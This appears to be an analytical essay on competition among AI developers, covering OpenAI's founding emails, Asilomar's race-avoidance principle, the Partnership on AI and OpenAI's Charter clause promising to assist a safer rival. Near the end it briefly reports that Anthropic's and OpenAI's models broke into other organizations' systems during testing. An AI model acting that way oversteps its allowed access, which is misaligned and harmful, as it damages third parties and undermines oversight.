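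Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's account, Musk donated less than $45 million to the nonprofit and other donors gave more than $90 million. Microsoft's investment was about seven times the combined total. Before the launch, Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and wrote that he would cover whatever others didn't provide. With that money, OpenAI might have stayed a nonprofit for longer, though not forever if Sutskever was right about costs.

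OpenAI's founders had once found it hard to accept working with Microsoft. In 2016, Microsoft offered them $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that required OpenAI to help promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that this made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the requirement. After the 2019 deal, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020.

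Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common account that they left in protest against the Microsoft deal. He said it made more sense to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's. The departures are therefore weaker evidence about commercialization than they might seem. But they turned one developer into two, which generally increases danger in the 2013 model.

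Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it didn't want to set off a race. Altman was also thinking about competitors when he emailed OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the startup Stability or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which emerged as evidence in Musk's lawsuit. Altman had presented openness in 2015 as a way to keep AI from belonging to one company, but in this email he recommended it as a way to keep new competitors out.

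OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Anchorage Daily News article *Musk wanted control over OpenAI, emails released by the company allege* (2024) says the release "fired the starting gun on the current AI arms race". Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but had not offered to the general public as a product. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a small startup because wrong answers would damage its reputation. The New York Times reported the same month that Google's management had declared a "code red".

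Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard misstated a fact about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. The two groups had shared an owner for nine years while competing for its hardware. In his 2017 memo, Sutskever had repeated a story that Google Brain's experiments used up DeepMind researchers' computing quotas.

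Google's reversal is the best evidence from these years that competition changed how careful a developer was, because we can compare the same company before and after a rival's launch. However, the caution Google gave up was mostly about embarrassing mistakes, not catastrophic risks. The merger fits the models less well. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams to make a race safer, whereas Google merged two teams into one to compete harder.

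### How the forecasts did

| Expected | Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Altman, 2015: everyone will have access to all that OpenAI develops | Wrong | OpenAI kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed |
| Cooperation | Brockman, 2018: OpenAI is on course to solve safety broadly within three years | Wrong | Nobody had by 2021 |
| Race | Altman, 2015: almost certainly nobody can stop AI development | Untestable | No deadline |
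| Race | Musk, 2016: DeepMind's chance of a "deep mind" passes 10% within three years | Untestable | No clear event or number |
| Race | Hibbard, 2016: few institutions will have enough computing | Right so far | A handful of companies train frontier models |
| Race | Sutskever, 2017: hardware spending must grow exponentially | Right | It did |
| Race | Brockman, 2017: for-profit from 2018, government project later | Partly right | For-profit in 2019, no government project |
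| Race | Musk, 2018: only Tesla could hope to rival Google | Wrong | OpenAI and Anthropic did |
| Race | Kokotajlo, 2021: several companies sell chatbots amid a boom by 2023 | Right | ChatGPT, Bard and others |
| Conditional | Slate Star Codex, 2015: after a hard takeoff, openness helps the careless | Untestable so far | No hard takeoff yet |
| Conditional | Sutskever, 2016: OpenAI should become less open as AI gets closer | Right | It did |
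| Conditional | Bostrom, 2017: open science could tighten a late race | Untestable so far | Developers became less open first |
| Conditional | Rosa and colleagues, 2017: a recognized winner-takes-all race by about 2032 | Partly right | The race came early, and its prize is unclear |
| Conditional | Musk, 2018: 0% for OpenAI without dramatic change | Untestable | Its resources changed within months |
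| Conditional | Musk, 2018: OpenAI needs billions per year immediately | Partly right | It needed billions, but not immediately |

The last two verdicts are debatable. The $1 billion OpenAI received in 2019 was a dramatic change from its earlier donations, but much less than billions per year. A critic could say that Musk was simply wrong, because OpenAI built GPT-3 with that money. Sutskever's forecast about openness also deserves only modest credit, because he helped make the decision that confirmed it.

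Forecasts about money and computing were the most accurate. These forecasts depended only on bigger experiments continuing to give better results, which people who had run such experiments were well placed to judge. The same people were bad at predicting when technical achievements would happen or who would win. None of the forecasts gave a probability that developers would cooperate, although that question matters most for the developers' later promises.

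### Which forecasters people remember

In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander begins his account of Kokotajlo's essay with "He got it all right" and then lists exceptions. The essay predicted that the US would restrict chip exports in 2024 and that AI would match people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. People read the essay today because its predictions did well, and they have forgotten most of the failed forecasts by other people.

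This matters because a large enough crowd of forecasters will always include someone who was lucky. If each of n people has a probability p of doing well by luck, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Luck is a poor explanation in this case, even though a hundred forecasters with a 2% chance each would have an 87% chance of producing at least one lucky success. Kokotajlo made dozens of connected claims, which makes each forecaster's chance of success by luck very small, and few others in 2021 wrote anything comparable. In *What 2026 looks like*, he asked critics who planned to use his errors against him to produce their own forecast from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

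Kokotajlo was fairly modest about his own forecasts. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had reasoned about the obvious next steps for existing technology and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He conceded that he had expected far more AI propaganda than anyone could observe by 2026, and that he had probably overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories. He also said others had been too bullish, including Dario Amodei, who by his account had expected AGI by then.

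Selection affects the OpenAI emails differently. Lawyers chose the court exhibits, and OpenAI published its own selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. The wording also differs in places between the two sets. In a September 2017 email to Musk and Altman, Sutskever writes that he and Brockman were considering a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement" in one version and "(even the non-solicit agreement)" in the other. This difference is trivial, but readers who rely on one version of a founder's words should know that others exist.

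In the emails, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman were writing to Musk, their most important donor, who told them in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". They therefore had reason to describe the competition as urgent and OpenAI's prospects as good. Musk had reason to describe those prospects as hopeless in January 2018, since he wanted Tesla to take over. Their private forecasts are therefore probably not much more candid than public ones.

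### Whether the founders started the race they feared

Several of the people who foresaw a race responded by founding a competitor. Benjamin Hoffman objected early on, arguing in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that however dangerous DeepMind might have been alone, a credible close competitor made it more dangerous. OpenAI was also publishing its results, which made it easier for others to join the race, and some of them might care less about safety than DeepMind or OpenAI did.

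Kokotajlo gave a similar account in 2025, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*. In his telling, Hassabis planned to reach AGI first with Google's resources and then use the lead to work on safety. Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, so they founded OpenAI, and some of its staff later left to form Anthropic. This is Kokotajlo's description of the plan ten years later, so it doesn't count as a forecast by Hassabis. The plan would have worked only if nobody came close to catching up, and DeepMind gave outsiders more reason to try the more openly it pursued the plan.

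The emails support the part about mistrust. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They told him the company structure he was proposing could make him a dictator too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that DeepMind didn't seem to welcome its new competitor. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had heard DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to the whole team the next day "to try to kill it".

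The founders had several answers to the charge. Altman argued that AI would come anyway, so staying out of the field would only leave it to Google. Another answer, which Brockman gave to a magazine's fact-checker in March 2016, was that many AIs of similar strength would be safer than one because they could keep any bad actor in check. He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". According to an October 2022 message that OpenAI later published, the company took investors' money because it needed so much capital that it saw no alternative, and its structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

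Altman's answer is the most important, but anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader can use it to justify a new competitor whenever they lose trust in that leader. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models. Anthropic's argument that safety-focused companies should be at the front has much the same form. Each founder may have been sincere, and even right about the leader of the day, but the number of companies in the race still grew.

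Alexander was worried about a careless developer losing control of an AI. The answer that many AIs of similar strength might restrain a villain who controls one doesn't address that. Sutskever's reply shows that he understood the objection. He proposed becoming less open later, which keeps research away from careless outsiders but doesn't address the competition between the developers who already have it.

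In the founders' favor, some of the competition predated OpenAI. When Brockman was hiring in early 2016, he reported that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Musk had earlier warned that a budget of $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and published it in 2017. Because the technique was public and companies were already spending heavily, one of them would probably have sold a capable chatbot during the 2020s even if OpenAI had never existed.

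OpenAI's founders seem to have brought the race forward, perhaps by a year or two, rather than created it. Google had a chatbot for well over a year without making it a general product, and Anthropic had one for months, but both released theirs only after OpenAI did. Hoffman was probably right that a close competitor would make the leader less careful, although OpenAI needed seven years and Microsoft's money to become one.

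## 2015–2017: the Asilomar principle and the first joint body

Developers made their first promises about safety and cooperation as mistrust grew among their founders. Google made the earliest one privately, to the founders of a company it wanted to buy.

### Google's terms for DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board for the laboratory. Hassabis later said the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that, under a further agreement, the board would control any AGI DeepMind built. Outsiders know these terms only from interviews and reporting, so they can't check the wording.

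The board seems to have met once, in 2015, at SpaceX's offices. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk reports that Musk, Hassabis, Google co-founder Larry Page and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless. Musk and Hoffman both backed OpenAI in December 2015, which gave Google an understandable reason not to invite them back. But Google could have kept the board going by appointing people with no stake in a competitor.

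DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks, and that a group made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

### OpenAI's announcement

Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. They wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, that it would share any patents with the world, and that it would "freely collaborate" with other institutions. Altman went further, telling an interviewer that everyone would have access to whatever the group developed. OpenAI committed to less than either statement in its certificate of incorporation, which said it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when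 applicable".

For about three years, OpenAI's conduct matched even the stronger version fairly well. It published papers and gave away software such as Gym, a set of practice environments for training AI systems. It became less open from GPT-2 onward. In August 2025 it again released language models that anyone could download, though not its best ones. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI never broke the certificate, because the company decides what is "applicable". But people who joined or donated because of what Altman said publicly got much less than they expected.

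### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. It was the first standing body in which the leading developers worked together on the effects of AI. Apple and OpenAI were not among the founders. Apple joined in January 2017, when the Partnership also named a board split equally between company and outside directors. One of the outside directors was Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

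The founders published eight tenets. In the last, they promised to strive for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers". They also promised to make AI robust and reliable, but they set no minimum standard and did not mention racing. They said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

The Partnership's most useful work has been practical guidance and shared information. A 2019 report described serious shortcomings in the software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2020 the Partnership launched a public database of AI incidents so that developers could learn from each other's failures. It later published advice on releasing risky research, labeling AI-generated media and deploying large models safely. None of this required a member to give up a competitive lead, and the Partnership had no inspectors or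 penalties to enforce its advice.

Conn noted in 2017 that most of the Partnership's members were Western, while companies in China were trying to catch up. The Chinese company Baidu joined in 2018 but left in 2020. The digital rights group Access Now resigned the same year, saying it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. The Partnership still brings companies, universities and charities together, and by 2025 its work included ways to detect failures in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In 2023, Google and Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in founding a separate body, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the safety of the most advanced models.

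### The meeting at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on beneficial AI from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA. Musk was one of the sponsors. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, gives the program and names more than 150 people who came. They include all three authors of the 2013 race model, and these people who led a major developer or went on to do so:

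| Attendee | Position in January 2017 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Head of DeepMind | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Larry Page | Head of Alphabet | Stepped down in 2019 |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Head of OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | Researcher at OpenAI | Head of Anthropic |
| Elon Musk | Co-founder of OpenAI | Founder of xAI |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind | Head of Microsoft AI |

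Staff at the Future of Life Institute had collected proposals from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a list. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), attendees suggested changes before the meeting, and the staff revised the list heavily. Small groups at Asilomar then discussed it, adding principles and sometimes producing competing versions of the same one. The institute surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90% of them supported, which left 23 principles.

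Even a 90 percent threshold doesn't show that the people who mattered most agreed. If 150 people voted, a principle could have passed with 15 against it, including all six people named in the table above. Attendees had agreed to keep the discussions private, so the public can't tell what Altman or Hassabis thought of any particular principle.

Scott Alexander attended the Asilomar conference and described it in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and found it funny to watch brilliant people debate them. Some attendees rolled their eyes, while others, by his girlfriend's account, nearly came to blows. He also reported that some were thinking about how close rivals might skip safety testing. Alexander took this to mean that teams in the same country need regulation, while the remedy between countries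 is cooperation. Under the principle the conference adopted, teams should cooperate in both cases.

### What the race-avoidance principle asks for

The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

A team could be a company, a group within one or a government laboratory. Google had two such teams at the time, Google Brain and DeepMind. Individuals signed the principles, and a researcher's signature doesn't bind an employer. It is also unclear whether a signature covers companies the signatory starts later, such as Musk's xAI.

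The most demanding part of the principle is "actively cooperate", because a team cannot satisfy it by working carefully on its own. The principle does not specify how much cooperation is required. Sharing one test result might be enough, or a team might have to delay a release so that a rival has no reason to rush.

"Safety standards" is the weakest part of the principle, because a team can cut corners only if there is a standard to fall short of. In 2017 carmakers and makers of industrial equipment had safety standards for their electronics, but nobody had agreed on the tests that an advanced AI system should pass before release. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Paul Christiano (another attendee) and colleagues, was the best-known attempt to define the technical problems, but it was a research agenda and contained no test that a company could pass or fail. The biologists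 of 1975 had been far more specific, matching types of experiment to levels of laboratory containment and naming some experiments that nobody should do yet.

Under the fourth principle, AI researchers and developers should have "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency." The principle resembles the Partnership's last tenet and does not specify who must act. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that he would treat race avoidance, the fifth principle, as part of this culture. That makes sense insofar as trust makes cooperation easier, but the two principles can conflict. In the 2013 model, a race between two bitter rivals can become more dangerous when each learns the other's capability. Developers that shared all their information could therefore follow the fourth principle and make the fifth harder to follow.

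The eighteenth principle, "AI Arms Race", concerns only lethal autonomous weapons, so the fifth is the only one of the 23 that deals directly with commercial racing.

### Who signed, and who objected

GeekWire reported soon after publication that more than 800 people supported the principles, including Musk and Hassabis. In 2018 the institute also named Jeff Dean, by then head of Google's AI research, as a supporter. Attending the conference doesn't show that Altman, Amodei or anyone else signed. By 2023 the principles had 5,720 signatures, according to the California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), which recites all the principles. Fewer than a third of the signatures came from AI and robotics researchers.

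Dan Weld, a computer scientist, signed the principles but told the institute that one of them bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI.

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) welcomed the principles as a major outcome of the conference, though all three of its founders had spoken there and one, Jaan Tallinn, was a sponsor. Lin was more guarded. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes him as saying that setting standards was harder in a field with "no cohesive identity".

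Hibbard, who had campaigned for openness in AI and was not invited, refused to sign. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, argued that the principles were so ambiguous that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret them, and that such trust had often proved misplaced. He wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system was for and how it worked. He answered the objection that this would help criminals by arguing that authorities could detect large AI systems by their use of processors, network capacity and electricity. He accepted that companies would lose some competitive advantage but thought the stakes justified it. His proposal would have made it easier to check whether developers were following the race-avoidance principle, although publishing how systems work might also have helped rivals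 catch up.

The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn about a related problem, which is that some countries and corporations have an interest in secrecy. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called corner-cutting "an act of selfishness", in which someone puts a private good above the public one. That may be too harsh, because a developer that sincerely believes its rival is reckless might cut corners to stop that rival from winning. Several founders described their own motives in roughly those terms.

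More recently, in *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan used the history of biotechnology to criticize the Asilomar model. They think the principles deserve scrutiny partly because so many of the signatories are wealthy and powerful.

### Were the promises kept?

| Promise | Specific enough to test? | Condition | What happened | Likely without the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: an ethics board for DeepMind | Yes, for anyone who can see the terms | None known, though its power over AGI depended on AGI | One reported meeting | No |
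| Google: no military use of DeepMind's technology | Yes, with the same limit | None known | Unclear; Google ended its own weapons pledge in 2025 | Perhaps, for a few years |
| OpenAI: publish and collaborate | Partly | "When applicable", for open-sourcing | Kept at first, then narrowed | Probably, at first |
| Partnership on AI: a culture of cooperation | No | None | Joint guidance, no enforcement | Less of it |
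| Asilomar: cooperate against corner-cutting | Barely | None | No agreed standard to measure against in 2017 | Unclear |

The last column is guesswork, but OpenAI's case is easier to judge than the others because Sutskever privately valued openness as a help with recruitment. OpenAI gave up little by being open before it had a product, and it became more secretive once it had one. By contrast, Google would hardly have created an ethics board for a laboratory of its own in 2014 if DeepMind's founders had not asked for one, and the founders lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the company.

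### Norms or rules

The Future of Life Institute published the principles hoping they would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals", according to its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Criticizing them for failing as a contract is therefore unfair.

The case for principles like these is that they change what people in a field can say and do without embarrassment. Alexander described a conference talk about a postdoc who studied AI safety in secret for fear of his professor's reaction, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. On Slate Star Codex, he credited the conference with making everyone aware that everyone else took the subject seriously, whether or not they all really agreed. A company whose leader has signed the race-avoidance principle can still cut corners, but it can't easily defend that in public, and its employees can quote the principle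 to management. OpenAI's Charter addressed the same danger a year later with a much more specific promise, the assist clause, though nobody can show that Asilomar caused it.

The institute has moved toward binding rules. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* quotes the Asilomar principle that advanced AI needs careful planning, and says this planning "is not happening" and that the laboratories are in an "out-of-control race". In 2025 the institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk did not sign, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. In February 2026 Max Tegmark, who had opened the Asilomar conference, said that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's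 internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act.

The institute still calls the Asilomar list one of the most influential sets of AI principles, which doesn't conflict with wanting laws. The biologists' recommendations of 1975 were also voluntary until the next year, when the US National Institutes of Health turned them into guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants, which most university biologists needed. Google and Facebook paid for their own research, so no funder could pressure them in the same way.

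## 2018–2026: OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival

In April 2018, fifteen months after the Asilomar conference, OpenAI published its Charter, which promised much more than cooperation on safety standards. OpenAI wrote that "if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we ...", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details "in case-by-case agreements", but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

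The promise fits OpenAI's description of its mission, which it would consider fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefits everyone. A careful rival's success was therefore supposed to be about as good as its own. In the 2013 race model, a team with that attitude has no enmity. If the runner-up is such a team, the leader can take full precautions, because the runner-up won't cut corners to overtake it. But the leader has to believe the promise in advance, so vague wording does harm long before anyone tries to use the clause.

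In the same document, OpenAI said that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. It therefore planned to stay at the front, but to step aside if a careful rival got ahead. These aims are compatible, but a company that thinks its influence depends on leading will probably be slow to admit that it has lost the lead.

### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, so that decision falls to OpenAI. It also gave no test for either term. The clause does not require a rival to be more safety-conscious than OpenAI, although people often shorten it to a promise to help a "safer" rival.

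The nonprofit's board would presumably decide whether to assist a rival. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for raising money from investors who want profit and then letting "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Helping a rival win would be about the largest such sacrifice they could make. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by staff of two advocacy groups, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the board of the company that would have to stop competing by September 2026, and six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

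A director who thinks well of a rival may also find it awkward to tell colleagues. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he calls this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and says he discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board. Any company might object to public criticism from its own director, but someone who wanted to invoke the assist clause would have to compare OpenAI with a rival in much the same way, at least in private.

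"Close" is the best-defined term in the promise because OpenAI gave it a number and a deadline. But OpenAI offered these only as an example, and the number is a probability that someone has to estimate. OpenAI's definition of AGI also doesn't include a way to measure how much economically valuable work AI still can't do.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing is easier to picture than its promise to assist. To stop competing, OpenAI would presumably have to end its own attempt to build AGI, though it might continue selling existing products. Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over chips, staff and models. The rival would have to agree to the terms, and it might want only some of the help, such as the chips but not the staff. If two careful projects were close to building AGI at the same time, helping one would mean working against the other.

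It is hard to see who could have enforced the promise before 2025. OpenAI made it to the world in general and got nothing in return, so a rival would have had trouble suing over it as a contract. State attorneys general supervise charities, but a court would have struggled to order a company to carry out agreements that had not been written.

### The merger approach of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Fan and Nguyen recount. Toner later testified that the decision started with concerns Sutskever had confided to her, according to Fortune (2026). In a memo to the independent directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Nobody gave a rival's progress toward AGI as a reason for the dismissal.

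Within days, the board reportedly approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, cited a person with direct knowledge who said the proposal was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter who said he declined both the job and the merger. The board then approached the technology executives Nat Friedman and Alex Wang before it chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*.

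Sutskever gave the first account under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He described a call between the board and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said the idea of a merger had made him "very unhappy". According to CTech, he said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, and that the talks ended soon after Anthropic raised "practical obstacles". Drew adds in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever remembered Anthropic expressing "excitement" at first. Marketing AI Institute guessed that the obstacles were the two companies' complicated agreements with investors.

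Toner publicly denied having arranged the call and disputed Sutskever's memory of what the other directors thought. At the trial in 2026 she was less dismissive of the idea itself. Asked about Amodei as chief executive, she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of the testimony, reports that by the time the idea came up, OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign and Mira Murati, the head of technology, no longer wanted to serve as interim chief executive.

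By all accounts, OpenAI's board and Anthropic discussed a merger, and Amodei might have led OpenAI if the plan had worked. It is unclear who made the first move. According to press reports from 2023, the board approached Anthropic, but Sutskever said in his deposition that he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The press also reported a quick refusal, while Sutskever remembered excitement. These accounts could both be true if Anthropic liked the idea of a merger more than Amodei liked the job, or people may have had different impressions of a chaotic weekend.

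None of these accounts describes anyone invoking the assist clause, and its condition wasn't met. OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything Anthropic had released, so Anthropic was not about to build AGI first. A merger would have joined two competitors, much as the clause might, but the directors wanted a new leader and a way to keep the company together.

Toner came closer to the clause's logic in a meeting after Altman's dismissal. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. The Charter gives her some support, since it allows OpenAI to fulfill its mission through others. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

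The episode is poor evidence of whether OpenAI would honor the clause, but it shows what would get in the way. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and he returned within five days. A board that decided to assist a rival could face the same revolt. OpenAI would then have stopped competing, but its researchers would continue their work elsewhere, perhaps at a company that had made no such promise.

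### The 2026 argument that the condition has been met

By 2026, Altman was forecasting AGI in about two years, the timeframe in the clause's example, and OpenAI's best models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. A blog post summarized in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argued on this basis that OpenAI already had to stop competing. By its reasoning, if at least one of those companies is value-aligned and safety-conscious, then a suitable project is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, so the promise applies.

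Altman's forecasts are weak support for the claim about timing. He has money to raise and reason to sound optimistic, and he can adjust what he means by AGI. His forecasts are also about OpenAI rather than a rival. Not For Private Gain cites an August 2026 interview in which he predicted that OpenAI would have something he would count as AGI, at least for internal use, before 2027. If he is right, AGI is easily close enough, but OpenAI will build it itself.

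Leaderboards are also a poor measure of which company is closest to AGI. They rank released models on particular tests, but a company's best model may be unreleased, and the order can change with each new release. There is no agreed way to measure how far any of these models is from AGI.

Rivals that are roughly level also expose a gap between the clause and its example. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and that the two chances are independent. The rival passes the better-than-even threshold. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

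$$1-(1-0.6)^2 = 0.84$$

Because the two companies are evenly matched, the rival comes first in half of those cases, or 42% of the time overall. With three evenly matched companies, each comes first only 31% of the time. A rival can therefore meet the example trigger and still, more likely than not, fail the clause's main condition, that it gets close to AGI "before we do".

The argument also requires someone to vouch for the rival. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for that rival, given why its founders left OpenAI. But OpenAI could point out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's own, broke into other organizations' systems during testing. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious of these, but OpenAI still wouldn't have to regard Anthropic as careful.

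The argument therefore fails, mostly because nobody has shown that a rival will probably build AGI before OpenAI does. The lack of an agreed measure is a weaker excuse. OpenAI gave a probability as its example of a trigger, and its chief executive makes forecasts about AGI in interviews, so the company could estimate a rival's chances too. If OpenAI had to wait for a measure that everyone accepted, the promise might never take effect. It is reasonable to ask OpenAI who makes this estimate and what it currently is.

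### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions. Under both agreements, the company shares the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors, although it owned only about 26% of the shares.

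That mission is broad enough to justify almost anything. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the mission statement in OpenAI's latest tax filing no longer contained the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The Charter is more specific, so its legal status matters.

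The two states describe that status differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says OpenAI committed to the company "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out the mission. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain reads the agreements as requiring the company to adopt the Charter, but its table of OpenAI's compliance lists the duty as publishing the Charter and marks OpenAI as compliant because the page is still online.

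OpenAI may be free to change the text of its Charter. The California agreement lists six changes that the company can't make without the nonprofit's written approval, and four for which the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting. Amending the Charter is on neither list. Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not cover an amendment. The California agreement also identifies the Charter by its web address, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI promised to publish the 2018 wording or whatever it later puts on that page.

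The parties agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only OpenAI and California's Attorney General are parties, so Anthropic couldn't sue under the agreement if OpenAI refused to help it. California's Attorney General might argue that deleting the clause broke a promise the state had relied on. Delaware's Attorney General represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Either official could press OpenAI to take the clause seriously, but forcing it to assist a particular rival would be much harder, because the Charter leaves the terms to later agreements.

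Another condition, which may matter more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If a decision to stop competing counts as such an issue, the directors can't refuse merely because shareholders would lose a lot of money. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, but neither state's published terms give it the power to order the company to help a competitor. Fried still doubts that the restructuring solved the underlying problem, according to a second article in Fortune (2026).

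### Two sets of principles

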